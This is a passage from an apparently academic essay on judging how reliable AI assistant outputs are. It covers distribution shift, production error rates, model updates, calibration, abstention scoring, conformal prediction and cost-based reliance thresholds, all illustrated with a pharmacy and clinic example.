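The weighted average behind the pharmacy and clinic figures works for any mix of queries. Let *a*ₖ be the accuracy on kind *k*, *p*ₖ that kind's share of the test queries, and *q*ₖ its share of the queries in actual use:

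test accuracy = Σ *p*ₖ*a*ₖ

deployment accuracy = Σ *q*ₖ*a*ₖ

If the accuracy on each kind stays the same, overall accuracy changes by Σ (*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ)*a*ₖ. For the move from the pharmacy to the clinic, the terms are:

| Kind of query | Change in share (points) | Accuracy | Effect on overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from a record | −40 | 100% | −40.0 |
| Routine, answered by the model | 0 | 95.5% | 0 |
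| Unusual combination | +31 | 90% | +27.9 |
| Garbled | +9 | 40% | +3.6 |
| All | 0 | | −8.5 |

Overall accuracy therefore falls from 97.6% to 89.1%. The clinic can do this calculation, known as reweighting, before it relies on any answers. It needs the pharmacy's results for each kind of query and a count of its own queries by kind, but it doesn't need the right answers to its own queries.

The clinic's estimate is less precise than the pharmacy's own score. The pharmacy's test included only 100 garbled queries, and such queries make up a tenth of the clinic's traffic, so chance errors in that small sample affect the clinic's estimate ten times as much as the pharmacy's score. Allowing for chance in all the samples, the clinic's estimate is 89.1%, give or take about 1.3 points, compared with 0.3 points for the pharmacy. If the clinic also sent a kind of query that the test had left out,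 such as questions about doses for infants, reweighting could not estimate the model's accuracy on it.

A clinic that knows how the two mixes differ, but not how the assistant does on each kind of query, can still limit how far accuracy might fall. The total variation distance between the mixes is half the sum of the differences in share, ignoring their signs:

½ × (0.40 + 0 + 0.31 + 0.09) = 0.40

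The distance between the two query mixes is the share of the pharmacy's queries that one would have to replace to get the clinic's mix. Accuracy cannot change by more than this share. In the worst case, the assistant answers all the replaced queries correctly and all their replacements incorrectly, so accuracy falls by 40 points.

This bound puts the clinic's accuracy between 57.6% and 100%. The range is too wide to be useful because it allows for the assistant getting every replacement wrong, when it actually gets 31.5 of every 40 right. The bound would guarantee that the clinic met a 95% bar only if the distance were 0.026 or less, which means only about one query in forty could differ in kind.

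The distance of 0.40 also limits the change in accuracy only if accuracy within each kind of query stays the same. A more general version of the bound drops that assumption by comparing individual queries together with their right answers. But few prompts from the clinic would match one from the pharmacy word for word, so that distance could be close to 1, and the bound would then allow accuracy to change by almost 100 points.

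### When accuracy within a kind changes

Reweighting fails if accuracy within a kind differs between the test and actual use. The clinic's unusual combinations might involve newer drugs than the pharmacy's, so that the assistant gets 80% of the clinic's unusual combinations right instead of 90%. The clinic's accuracy would then be 85.1%, but reweighting the pharmacy's results would still give 89.1%. Splitting unusual combinations by the age of the drug might fix this, but only if someone recognized the need for the split and the pharmacy's test included enough of the newer drugs.

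A finer split does not help when the right answers change. Suppose a regulator issues a warning about a drug that appears in 5% of the pharmacy's copied answers, and the database's maintainers fail to add it. The next month, 350 copied answers are wrong. Accuracy falls from 97.6% to 94.1%, below the 95% bar, although the pharmacists sent the same queries as before and received the same answers. Reweighting predicts no fall because the mix of queries hasn't changed.

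### Error rates in real use

Developers have the best evidence about accuracy in real use, because they can see the conversations. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, gives error rates for real ChatGPT conversations. With gpt-5-main, the faster version of the model, 9.6% of factual claims were wrong and 11.6% of responses contained at least one major false claim. With gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%.

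On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model answered 46% of the questions correctly and 49% incorrectly, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. A user who took the benchmark as a forecast would have expected the model to be wrong about half the time, but in actual use about one claim in ten was wrong. The comparison is rough, since one figure counts questions and the other counts claims, and browsing probably helped in actual use. Benchmark designers often choose hard questions, because easy ones do not separate good models from bad, so real use can be easier than the test as well as harder.

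Error rates for real traffic also depend on how the developer counts errors. The news site Aigazine reports a later OpenAI comparison, on prompts designed to resemble real conversations, in which GPT-5 Thinking got about 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of its responses. The share of false claims is far lower than in the launch figures, but the share of responses with a major error is higher. If Aigazine copied the numbers correctly, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed the prompts, the grading or the way it divides a response into claims.

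In its 2026 system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, OpenAI compares models on difficult prompts drawn largely from real conversations. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users flagged an error by an earlier model, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. Another language model with web access checks the answers for errors. OpenAI warns that the results do not show how often errors occur in ordinary use, so changes between models are more informative than the error rates themselves.

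The table below compares those changes with scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health advice, and on its version for clinicians. The figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August versions of two models, Sol and the smaller Luna. The first two rows cover only flagged conversations.

| Change of model | Change in factual errors | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
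|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Responses with an error: 18% fewer | 56.8 to 54.0 | 45.9 to 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Responses with an error: 3% fewer | 54.0 to 56.5 | 48.1 to 51.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Luna | Over 60% lower on high-stakes prompts, about 30% lower on the other two sets | 51.4 to 53.3 | 38.4 to 44.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol | About 60% lower on all three sets | 51.4 to 55.0 | 38.4 to 54.0 |

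The HealthBench score fell by 2.8 points when responses with an error became 18% less common, and rose by 2.5 points when they became 3% less common. These results are compatible because HealthBench covers a single field and rewards more than factual accuracy, but a clinic could not use the score to predict how many false statements its staff would see.

GPT-5.5 also shows why it matters whether errors are counted per claim or per response. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. But because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response, its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error. A pharmacist who acts on a whole answer needs the per-response figure.

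Testing on flagged conversations probably also overstates progress. These conversations contain questions that earlier models got wrong, so a new model with the same overall accuracy but different weaknesses would do better on them. DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on such conversations than the previous model. The reduction in ordinary use may well have been smaller.

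*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, was independent of the assistants' developers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a major problem with accuracy, such as invented or outdated details, in 20%.

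The 20% figure is closer to what the pharmacist would call an error. It is also close to the figure in OpenAI's chart for GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time of the study, which made a major false claim in 20.6% of responses. This may be a coincidence, because the questions and definitions differ. The broadcasters chose the questions themselves, so their sample is another test distribution. All four assistants have also since moved to newer models.

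### Updates and what users have learned

Users learn a tool's strengths by working with it. Hatherley cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted this knowledge, and people working with the model did much worse until they relearned when to rely on it. He argues that this relearning is slower when even experts cannot tell why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input, a problem he calls "update opacity."

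An update can harm users even if it makes the model more accurate. Suppose a pharmacist knows that the assistant is weak on unusual combinations. She looks up those and garbled queries herself and relies on the assistant for the rest, so she accepts 90 wrong answers in 10,000. An update then cuts the error rate on unusual combinations from 10% to 4% but raises it on routine queries from 4.5% to 6%. Overall accuracy rises from 97.6% to 97.8%, but the pharmacist still checks the same kinds of query, so she now accepts 120 wrong answers in 10,000.

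She may not have long to relearn, because ChatGPT's everyday model changed four times between March and August 2026, or about once every five or six weeks. At twenty queries a working day, she would send about 500 between changes, 45 of them about unusual combinations. At an error rate of 10%, four or five of those 45 answers would be wrong, and she would have to catch most of them to notice a pattern.

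A model's name doesn't always identify the version. In August 2026 OpenAI released a new GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT while the July version stayed in use under the same name in Codex, its coding tool. Updates can also improve one thing and worsen another. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then the default model, and reported 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory responses in conversations about mental distress. Its rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52%.

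Hatherley considers several remedies. Developers could explain why two versions gave different outputs for similar patients, but these explanations would only approximate what had changed inside the model. They could issue "update cards" that summarise each change, but general figures may not help a user with a particular case. A card with the news that accuracy had risen to 97.8% would have misled the pharmacist. Developers could also favour updates that preserve what the old version got right. This would protect the habits she formed with the old version, though it might rule out some more accurate models.

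Ferrario and Hatherley propose disclosing only changes that cross a threshold of importance, to avoid overloading users. In the pharmacist's case, the threshold would have to apply to each kind of query separately, because overall accuracy changed by only a quarter of a point.

Human advisers change their minds too, sometimes without saying so. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about why her advice changed, which makes the change much easier to assess.

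### What each standard requires after a shift

A conditional guarantee still holds when the mix of queries changes. If the presupposed conditions are met, a copied answer is as certain to be right at the clinic as at the pharmacy, and nobody has to repeat a test. But the conditions are met for only 3,000 of the clinic's 10,000 queries, compared with 7,000 of the pharmacy's.

The guarantee also still holds despite the regulator's missed warning, but this does little to help users. The records for that drug were no longer current, so the guarantee did not cover the 350 wrong answers. Someone therefore has to keep checking that the conditions hold. If an update changes the program that copies the records, someone also has to show again that it copies them correctly.

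A statistical licence to rely on a model requires a new accuracy measurement whenever the mix of inputs, the right answers or the model may have changed. An update or a move to a new site should suspend the licence until someone takes that measurement. Slower changes are harder to notice, so the licence should also have an expiry date. Suppose accuracy is 97.6%, the required minimum is 95%, and experience suggests that accuracy falls by at most half a point a month. The licence would then last about five months unless a new measurement extended it.

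For a process reliabilist, the pharmacist's belief may still be justified after the licence expires, if the assistant is in fact still reliable. But the hospital needs evidence that it is reliable, and last year's test results become weaker evidence as the queries, the drugs and the model change.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, providers will have to monitor these systems after release and obtain a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Many updates do not count as substantial modifications but can still change how users should rely on the outputs.

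### Monitoring without right answers

Measuring accuracy requires right answers, which are hard to obtain, but a new mix of queries is easy to detect without them. Counting a few hundred queries would show that unusual combinations make up 40% of the clinic's traffic instead of 9%. Neither counting nor any other monitoring limited to queries and answers would reveal the missed warning, because the queries and answers stayed the same.

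Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a related result about pre-deployment checks by constructing two models that differ only in how they respond to a feature absent from the test data. The two get identical results for accuracy, calibration and every other check on their predictions, but one fails when the feature appears in actual use. For example, an assistant that answered "yes" to any query containing a certain batch number would pass every test that left that number out. To find the fault in advance, someone would have to look inside the model, which customers of a commercial model usually cannot do.

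The theorem does not cover monitors that watch inputs after deployment, but Shakhovska and colleagues also built one. On a dataset of climate discussions, it predicted errors up to six years ahead without access to correct answers, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Using it to decide when a system should abstain reduced errors by 28%. These results are promising, but a rank correlation shows only that the monitor's signal tended to be higher when errors were more frequent. A hospital that wants to know whether accuracy is still above 95% would first have to calibrate the signal against known errors. It could not rely on the model's own confidence instead, because that can become unreliable under the same shift.

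Developers can also test a new model on recent traffic. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, had the new model write the final response, and used automated labelling to estimate how often it would produce disallowed content. When OpenAI applied the method to GPT-5.4 Thinking, the estimates did not match what that model had done in actual use. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

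Users supply some right answers for free when they report errors. But they report only the errors they notice, and relying on an output means not checking it. As more people rely on a model, users can report fewer errors even if the model has not improved.

Checking a random sample is more dependable, and the sample need not be large. Suppose the pharmacy checks 300 random answers a month against the current literature, not the assistant's own database, and raises an alarm if it finds 13 or more errors. It will raise a false alarm in about 3% of ordinary months and catch a fall in accuracy to 94.1% about nine times in ten. Sampling copied answers separately takes even less work. They should contain no errors, so one error is enough to raise an alarm. If 5% of them are wrong, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

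## From average reliability to a single output

The pharmacy can learn from a random sample how often its assistant is right, but the pharmacist has to decide about the one answer on her screen. Some philosophers think a good average is the wrong kind of support for that decision, because a user should rely on an output only if she is in a position to know that it is correct. Computer scientists have tried to address the same problem by attaching to each output a signal of how likely it is to be right.

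### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) discusses an example from DeGrave and colleagues, a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. A hospital trains the model on public images. The X-rays of patients with Covid come from one collection and those of patients without it from another, and the collections differ in how much space is visible above the patients' shoulders. The model learns to use this difference, so it does extremely well on test images from the same collections but less well on images from elsewhere.

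Vandenburgh thinks relying on this model for diagnosis would be inappropriate even if it worked reasonably well in practice. A correct diagnosis from it resembles a correct reading from a stopped clock. If a clock stopped at 8:14 and someone happens to look at it at 8:14, she has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, since clocks are usually right, but she doesn't know the time.

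He finds a closer parallel in the Blue Bus case, a well-known legal example. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence of who operated it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. Blaming Blue Bus for every such crash would be right four times in five, but the figure seems insufficient to hold the company liable because it has no direct connection to this crash. Similarly, a model that almost never reports a rare disease is accurate even if its outputs have nothing to do with who is ill.

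His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person may stop inquiring into a question and act on an answer only if she is in a position to know that the answer is correct.
2. Someone who relies on a model's output stops inquiring and acts on it.
3. Users of an accurate model may not be in a position to know that its outputs are correct.
4. So a model's accuracy is not enough to entitle its users to rely on it.

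To support premise 3, Vandenburgh uses a condition on knowledge that philosophers call safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. In terms of possible worlds, which are ways things could have been, a belief *p* in world *w* is safe if:

> *p* is true in every world *w*′ where the person still believes *p* and the distance *d*(*w*, *w*′) is less than ε.

The belief about the time is unsafe because the clock would still have shown 8:14 a minute later. The belief about the bus is unsafe because another company could easily have caused the crash and left the same evidence. For a belief based on a model's output, the relevant worlds are the nearby ones in which the model gives the same output.

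It is hard to say which possibilities are nearby. Comparing images pixel by pixel gives the wrong results. If the patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel might have changed, though the difference is trivial. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, no pixel would differ, but that possibility is remote. Vandenburgh suggests counting a possibility as nearby if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. Suppose a model mistakes SARS for Covid. In a hospital with hardly any SARS patients, its Covid diagnoses can be safe. In a hospital with many, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because each patient it diagnoses with Covid could easily have had SARS.

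Safety doesn't require a model to ignore every irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It computes *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*, where *y* is an irrelevant feature that is also 0 or 1, and reports 1 if *z* is above 0.5. The irrelevant feature affects *z*, but the report is always right, because *z* is 0 when *x* is 0 and at least 1 when *x* is 1.

A reliabilist can reply that faults like the X-ray model's matter only if they lower accuracy over the right range of cases. Vandenburgh attributes a view like this to Mishra, and it deals with most of his examples. The X-ray model is less accurate on images from other hospitals, so anyone who counts those images already has a statistical reason not to rely on it. The SARS problem would also show up as a high error rate among the second hospital's Covid diagnoses.

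If nearness depends on probability, safety can be a worse guide than the error rate. Suppose a possible error counts as near when its probability is at least 1%. One "yes" from the pharmacy assistant has a single possible source of error, with a probability of 2%. Another has 45 unrelated sources, each with a probability of 0.1%. The first answer is unsafe and the second is safe, even though the second is more than twice as likely to be wrong. The verdict also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we count the 45 sources as one possibility, its probability is 4.5% and the second answer is unsafe too.

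Testing for safety is still useful because it can expose a fault before the fault causes errors in use. DeGrave and colleagues made images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients' X-rays, and the model did worse on them. A hospital that measured accuracy only on its usual patients could have missed this fault.

### The widget inspectors

Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, argues against the idea that a high proportion of true beliefs justifies a belief. In his example, one in every thousand widgets from a factory is defective. Smith, an inspector who knows this, stamps every widget "OK" without looking at it, so he is right 999 times in 1,000. Jones tests each widget carefully with a detector, but small mistakes in using it give her an error rate of 0.3%. Smith therefore has the better record, but Adler holds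 that Jones can come to know that a widget is sound and Smith cannot. If a widget were defective, Smith would still believe it was sound, but Jones would not.

Smith's method shows how little overall accuracy can mean. A test that always gives the result "fine" is 99.9% accurate when one item in a thousand is defective, and it never finds a defect. But the example is less damaging to reliabilism if one counts each inspector's verdicts separately. If Jones errs equally often on sound and defective widgets, the results for a million widgets are:

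| Inspector and verdict | Times given | Times wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith: "OK" | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Jones: "OK" | 996,006 | 3 | 99.9997% |
| Jones: "Defect" | 3,994 | 2,997 | 25% |

Jones's "OK" is wrong about three times in a million and Smith's a thousand times, so a reliabilist can explain why Jones's is the better basis for belief. Adler considers a similar reply, in which a third inspector, Brown, combines the detector's reading with the known rate of defects and reaches the same 99.9997%. Adler thinks this doesn't help, because when the detector indicates a defect, Brown must still either accept the reading outright or allow for some chance of error.

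It seems right to allow for Jones's error rate, since three in four of her "defective" readings are false alarms. Adler resists this. He regards her mistakes as interference from outside her method, so she can still know the result whenever nothing interferes. That may be a reasonable account of knowledge, but a manager who threw away every widget Jones called defective would mostly throw away good ones.

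The pharmacy assistant's "yes" to a routine query is right 95.5% of the time, but the assistant approves 85 of the 200 dangerous combinations among those queries. Applying Adler's counterfactual test to these figures shows that if a combination is dangerous, there is a 42.5% chance that the assistant will approve it.

### Does reliance require knowledge?

Vandenburgh's first premise is most plausible for unqualified assertions. Adler observes that if Smith announced that a particular widget had no defect, his manager would correct him by saying that he is only *almost sure*. Likewise, a pharmacist who tells a customer "these are safe together" presents herself as knowing it. If she has only a success rate, "almost certainly safe" would be more accurate.

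The premise is much less plausible for action. Suppose someone leaves an umbrella on a bus in the same city and doesn't notice which company runs it. She should phone Blue Bus first, although she doesn't know that the bus was theirs. A defender of the premise could say that she is acting on something she does know, that there is an 80% chance it was theirs. But then the pharmacist can act on her knowledge that answers like this one are right 97.6% of the time, so the premise no longer rules out relying on a track record.

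Courts also have specifically legal reasons to reject the bus statistic. If market share were enough for liability, Blue Bus would pay for every crash in the city involving an unidentified bus, and its competitors would pay for none, however badly they drove. Someone whom a model labels a criminal could similarly object to being judged by statistics, but that objection doesn't apply when the question is whether two drugs interact.

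Even for assertion, a rule that requires knowledge has the same drawback as appropriate reliance, because the pharmacist cannot apply it until she knows which outputs are right. She needs something she can observe that differs between right and wrong outputs.

### Calibration and discrimination

The most common signal of this kind is a confidence score. Users need two different things from it. One is calibration, which means that the scores match the frequencies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, illustrate it with a weather forecaster, following the statistician Philip Dawid: on the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. For a model, the condition is that for every level of confidence *c*:

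P(answer is right | confidence is *c*) = *c*

The other is discrimination, which means right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A uniform score of 97.6% is perfectly calibrated on the pharmacy's traffic overall, but its AUC is 0.5. If the assistant instead gave scores of 100% to copied answers, 95.5% to routine ones, 90% to answers about unusual combinations and 40% to answers to garbled queries, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.91. These scores would also stay calibrated at the clinic, where a uniform 97.6% would be 8.5 points too high.

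Scores can also discriminate without being calibrated. Halving all four scores would leave the AUC at 0.91, but a pharmacist who took the halved scores literally would think even copied answers were right only half the time.

Better scores still don't separate every right answer from every wrong one. All 2,000 routine answers would have a score of 95.5%, including the 90 wrong ones. A calibrated score is the success rate for the answers that received that score, so it is a form of similar-case reliability in which cases count as similar if they have the same score.

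Recent measurements suggest that calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested four small open models at three stages of training. After preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, the gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 percentage points wider on average, although accuracy had hardly changed. Rescaling each model's scores with a single fitted number restored calibration to about its earlier level. Neither preference optimisation nor rescaling changed discrimination much.

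Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report a more alarming result. They asked models from four open families how confident they were in their answers and found AUCs between 0.28 and 0.36, so confidence tended to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Taken at face value, an AUC of 0.28 is quite informative, because reversing the ranking would give 0.72. That is close to the 0.757 they obtained from token entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. The reversal may be largely due to their choice of questions, some of which asked about invented syndromes and conference talks that never happened. A model that doesn't recognise the trick can only answer such questions by making something up, and invented answers can be very fluent. It would be risky to assume that the same reversal holds for ordinary queries.

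### Declining to answer

Given a usable score, a model can abstain when the score is too low. Developers have had little incentive to make models do this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model gains by guessing. They propose adding a confidence target *t* to each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

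*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the target. A wrong answer costs 1 point when *t* is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 and 9 points when it is 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which is evidently a slip.)

With a target of 0.95, a wrong answer costs 19 points. If the pharmacy assistant answered all 10,000 queries, it would score 9,760 − 19 × 240 = 5,200. If it used its scores for each kind of query and abstained on the unusual and garbled ones, it would score 8,910 − 19 × 90 = 7,200. At the clinic, the same policy would score 3,200, while answering everything would score −11,800. An assistant that had 97.6% confidence in every answer would never abstain at either site. (The right target depends on the cost of errors.)

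*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested an equivalent rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than if they had abstained every time. So fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at the 0.75 target, and fewer than 90% at the 0.9 target. A user who treated the stated target as a minimum level of accuracy would have been wrong about all four models at both targets. Newer models may do better, and these questions were unusually hard.

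The researchers had each model answer twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if they were inconsistent. This simple check improved the scores of all four models at every target. Under ordinary scoring it lowered their accuracy, which helps explain why developers might not adopt it.

The smaller models in Moon's study hardly followed the target. At a target of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Someone who saw only the 91% might have concluded that the models were being careful, when they were responding to the wording of the prompt rather than the target.

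Other models fall between these extremes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that Gemma 27B abstained more when its confidence was lower, but without a stated target it kept answering until its confidence fell to about 39%. Moon reports that they also found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when its instructions set the threshold at only 10%.

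Developers can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, adjusted the resulting probabilities using questions with known answers, and accepted only answers whose adjusted probability was above the target. When Moon adjusted and tested on the same set of questions, this policy accepted 46% of answers at a target of 0.5, and 71% of those were right. At 0.75, it accepted 17%, and 82% were right. When Moon adjusted on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the policy accepted 29% of answers at 0.75 and did worse than accepting none. Scores calibrated for a pharmacy could fail at a clinic in the same way.

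### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, offers a mathematical guarantee. It replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. A simple version works as follows:

1. Collect *n* queries with known right answers that developers did not use to train the model.
2. Give each query an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
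3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and find the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new query, include every answer whose error score is no higher than that.

With 999 queries and a miss rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 950th lowest score. Suppose the new query is exchangeable with the other 999, which means all orderings of the 1,000 queries are equally probable. Ignoring ties, the error score of its right answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It has a 95% chance of ranking among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains the right answer. This works even with a bad model, although the sets are larger.

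Statisticians call this 95% the coverage of the sets. "Coverage" can also mean how often a user has something to rely on, which is a different quantity. For a yes-or-no question, a set that contains both answers always includes the right one, but the pharmacist learns nothing from it. If 40% of the sets contain both answers and none is empty, the 5% that miss the right answer all fall among the 60% with a single answer, so those single-answer sets are wrong about 8.3% of the time.

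Exchangeability holds if the test queries and the new query are random draws from the same traffic. It fails if the test queries come from the pharmacy and the new one from the clinic, or if the right answers have changed since the test, so the guarantee is as vulnerable to distribution shift as an ordinary test score.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% is an average over users. The sets could contain the right answer for 100% of the queries from nine-tenths of users and for only 50% of the queries from the rest, since 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. If the remaining tenth are the people who ask about rare drugs, the guarantee is of little use to them.

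One remedy is to run the procedure separately for each group, which gives every group its own guarantee as long as someone defines the groups in advance and has enough test queries from each. For 95% coverage, each group needs at least 19 test queries. With fewer, the cut-off lies beyond the highest score, and every set has to include all possible answers.

Ideally, each query would have its own 95% guarantee. Vovk, and independently Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved in the early 2010s that no method can provide this in a useful form without assumptions about the distribution. The reasoning is fairly simple for a yes-or-no question. A query that includes a patient's full medical history, for example, is so specific that it will almost certainly never occur twice. Two distributions can be identical except in a tiny region around this query, where the right answer is "yes" in one and "no"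 in the other.

If the region is small enough, the test data will almost certainly contain no queries from it. The data then look the same under both distributions, so the method produces the same sets. The set for this query must include "yes" at least 95% of the time to guarantee 95% under the first distribution, and "no" at least 95% of the time to guarantee it under the second. It must therefore include both answers at least 90% of the time, which makes it nearly useless.

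The result doesn't apply to a query that comes up often enough to have its own record. It also doesn't affect the guarantee for copied answers, which depends on a proof about the copying program. For any other query, a useful guarantee needs an assumption, for example that the assistant does about equally well on patients with similar histories. The assumption may well be true, but the test data alone can't establish it for that query.

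### Testing one recommendation

All these methods need questions with known answers. Often there are none, for example when a manager asks a model which of two job candidates to hire. For such cases, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate", which tests whether a model keeps to its recommendation when someone repeats or varies the question. One of the paper's example questions is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students.

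| Test | Change to the question | Example | Rating if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | None | The same question ten more times | No warrant |
| Rewording | Different wording, same decision | Which of the two is worse? | No warrant |
| Narrowing | A more specific case | Engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| Extension | A broader or related case | High-school students | Basic warrant |

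A recommendation that survives every test gets the rating "strong warrant". If it fails more than one, the earliest failure determines the rating.

Vardi and Sedoc applied the tests to 100 questions with two options each and no verifiable answer, using seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 36 recommendations rated strong and 25 rated as having no warrant. For Llama 3.1 8B, 81 had no warrant. The ratings differed from the models' stated confidence. When asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, two models reported 100% confidence but changed their recommendation when asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 45% confidence when asked whether Spanish or Russian was more useful to learn, but its recommendation passed every test.

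To check whether the ratings were meaningful, the researchers asked about 20 people to answer each question. People agreed more on questions where the model's recommendation had a higher rating. The rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six models and too weak to be significant for Llama 3.1 8B. The rewording test contributed a lot to this result, while the extension test added nothing statistically significant for any model.

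People often share mistakes, so agreement among them does not guarantee truth. A second experiment came closer to measuring truth. It used 40 further questions, and domain experts had identified the better option for 30 of them. On those 30, every recommendation rated above "no warrant" matched the experts' choice. This is encouraging, but the questions were written to have different levels of warrant, and ordinary questions may be less clear-cut. Also, if the recommendations rated "no warrant" usually matched the experts' choice too, a higher rating would add little evidence that a recommendation is right.

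For a question with a right answer, instability is strong evidence that a model is unreliable. If the pharmacy assistant outputs "yes" six times in ten and "no" the other four, it cannot be right more than 60% of the time on that question, whichever answer is correct. Stability doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, though, because a consistent assistant can repeat the same mistake every time.

An answer that stays the same when the query is repeated can still be more likely to be right. Suppose the pharmacy repeats its 2,000 routine queries and 200 answers change, 50 of which were originally wrong. The 1,800 stable answers then include the other 40 errors, so their error rate is 2.2%, compared with 4.5% for all 2,000 original answers. The pharmacist has good reason to look up the 200 answers that changed.

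Vardi and Sedoc took the idea of varying the question partly from work on safety, which requires an answer to remain *true* in nearby cases where the model still gives it. Their certificate checks only whether the answer stays the same. If changing "hydroxyzine" to "hydralazine" turned a safe combination into a dangerous one, an assistant that kept answering "yes" would be stable but wrong. Testing for that mistake requires pairs of similar queries with different right answers, and someone has to know those answers in advance.

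## How high the required reliability should be

None of the methods for estimating a model's reliability determines how much reliability is enough. The 95% bar in the pharmacy example was arbitrary. A better bar takes into account the harm errors cause and the resources needed to prevent them.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a check costs *c* and catches every error, and an uncaught error costs *L*. If an answer has probability *r* of being right, relying on it has an expected cost of (1 − *r*)*L*, while checking it costs *c* either way. Relying without a check is therefore cheaper when:

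*r* > 1 − *c*/*L*

With *c* = 2 and *L* = 100, the threshold is 98%, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.98. If an error costs 10,000, it rises to 99.98%. If a check costs 20 and an error 100, it falls to 80%. For the monthly traffic at the two sites, the original costs give these totals:

| Policy | Pharmacy | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on every answer | 24,000 | 109,000 |
| Check every answer | 20,000 | 20,000 |
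| Check only answers without a matching record | 6,000 | 14,000 |

Checking only the unmatched answers is best at both sites, because copied answers are above the 98% threshold and every other kind is below it. The clinic has to check more than twice as many answers as the pharmacy, but both check the same kinds.

The mix of queries matters more when users can't tell the kinds apart. Suppose a pharmacist has to treat copied and routine answers as one group. At the pharmacy, where the group is 99% reliable, the pharmacist can rely on it and check the rest, for a monthly loss of 11,000 units. At the clinic, where the group is 98.2% reliable, the same policy leads to a loss of 19,000, barely less than checking everything. If the clinic's copied answers fell from 3,000 a month to below 2,500, the group's reliability would drop below 98% and the staff should check it too. Labeling copied answers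 would reduce the loss by 5,000 units a month at either site.

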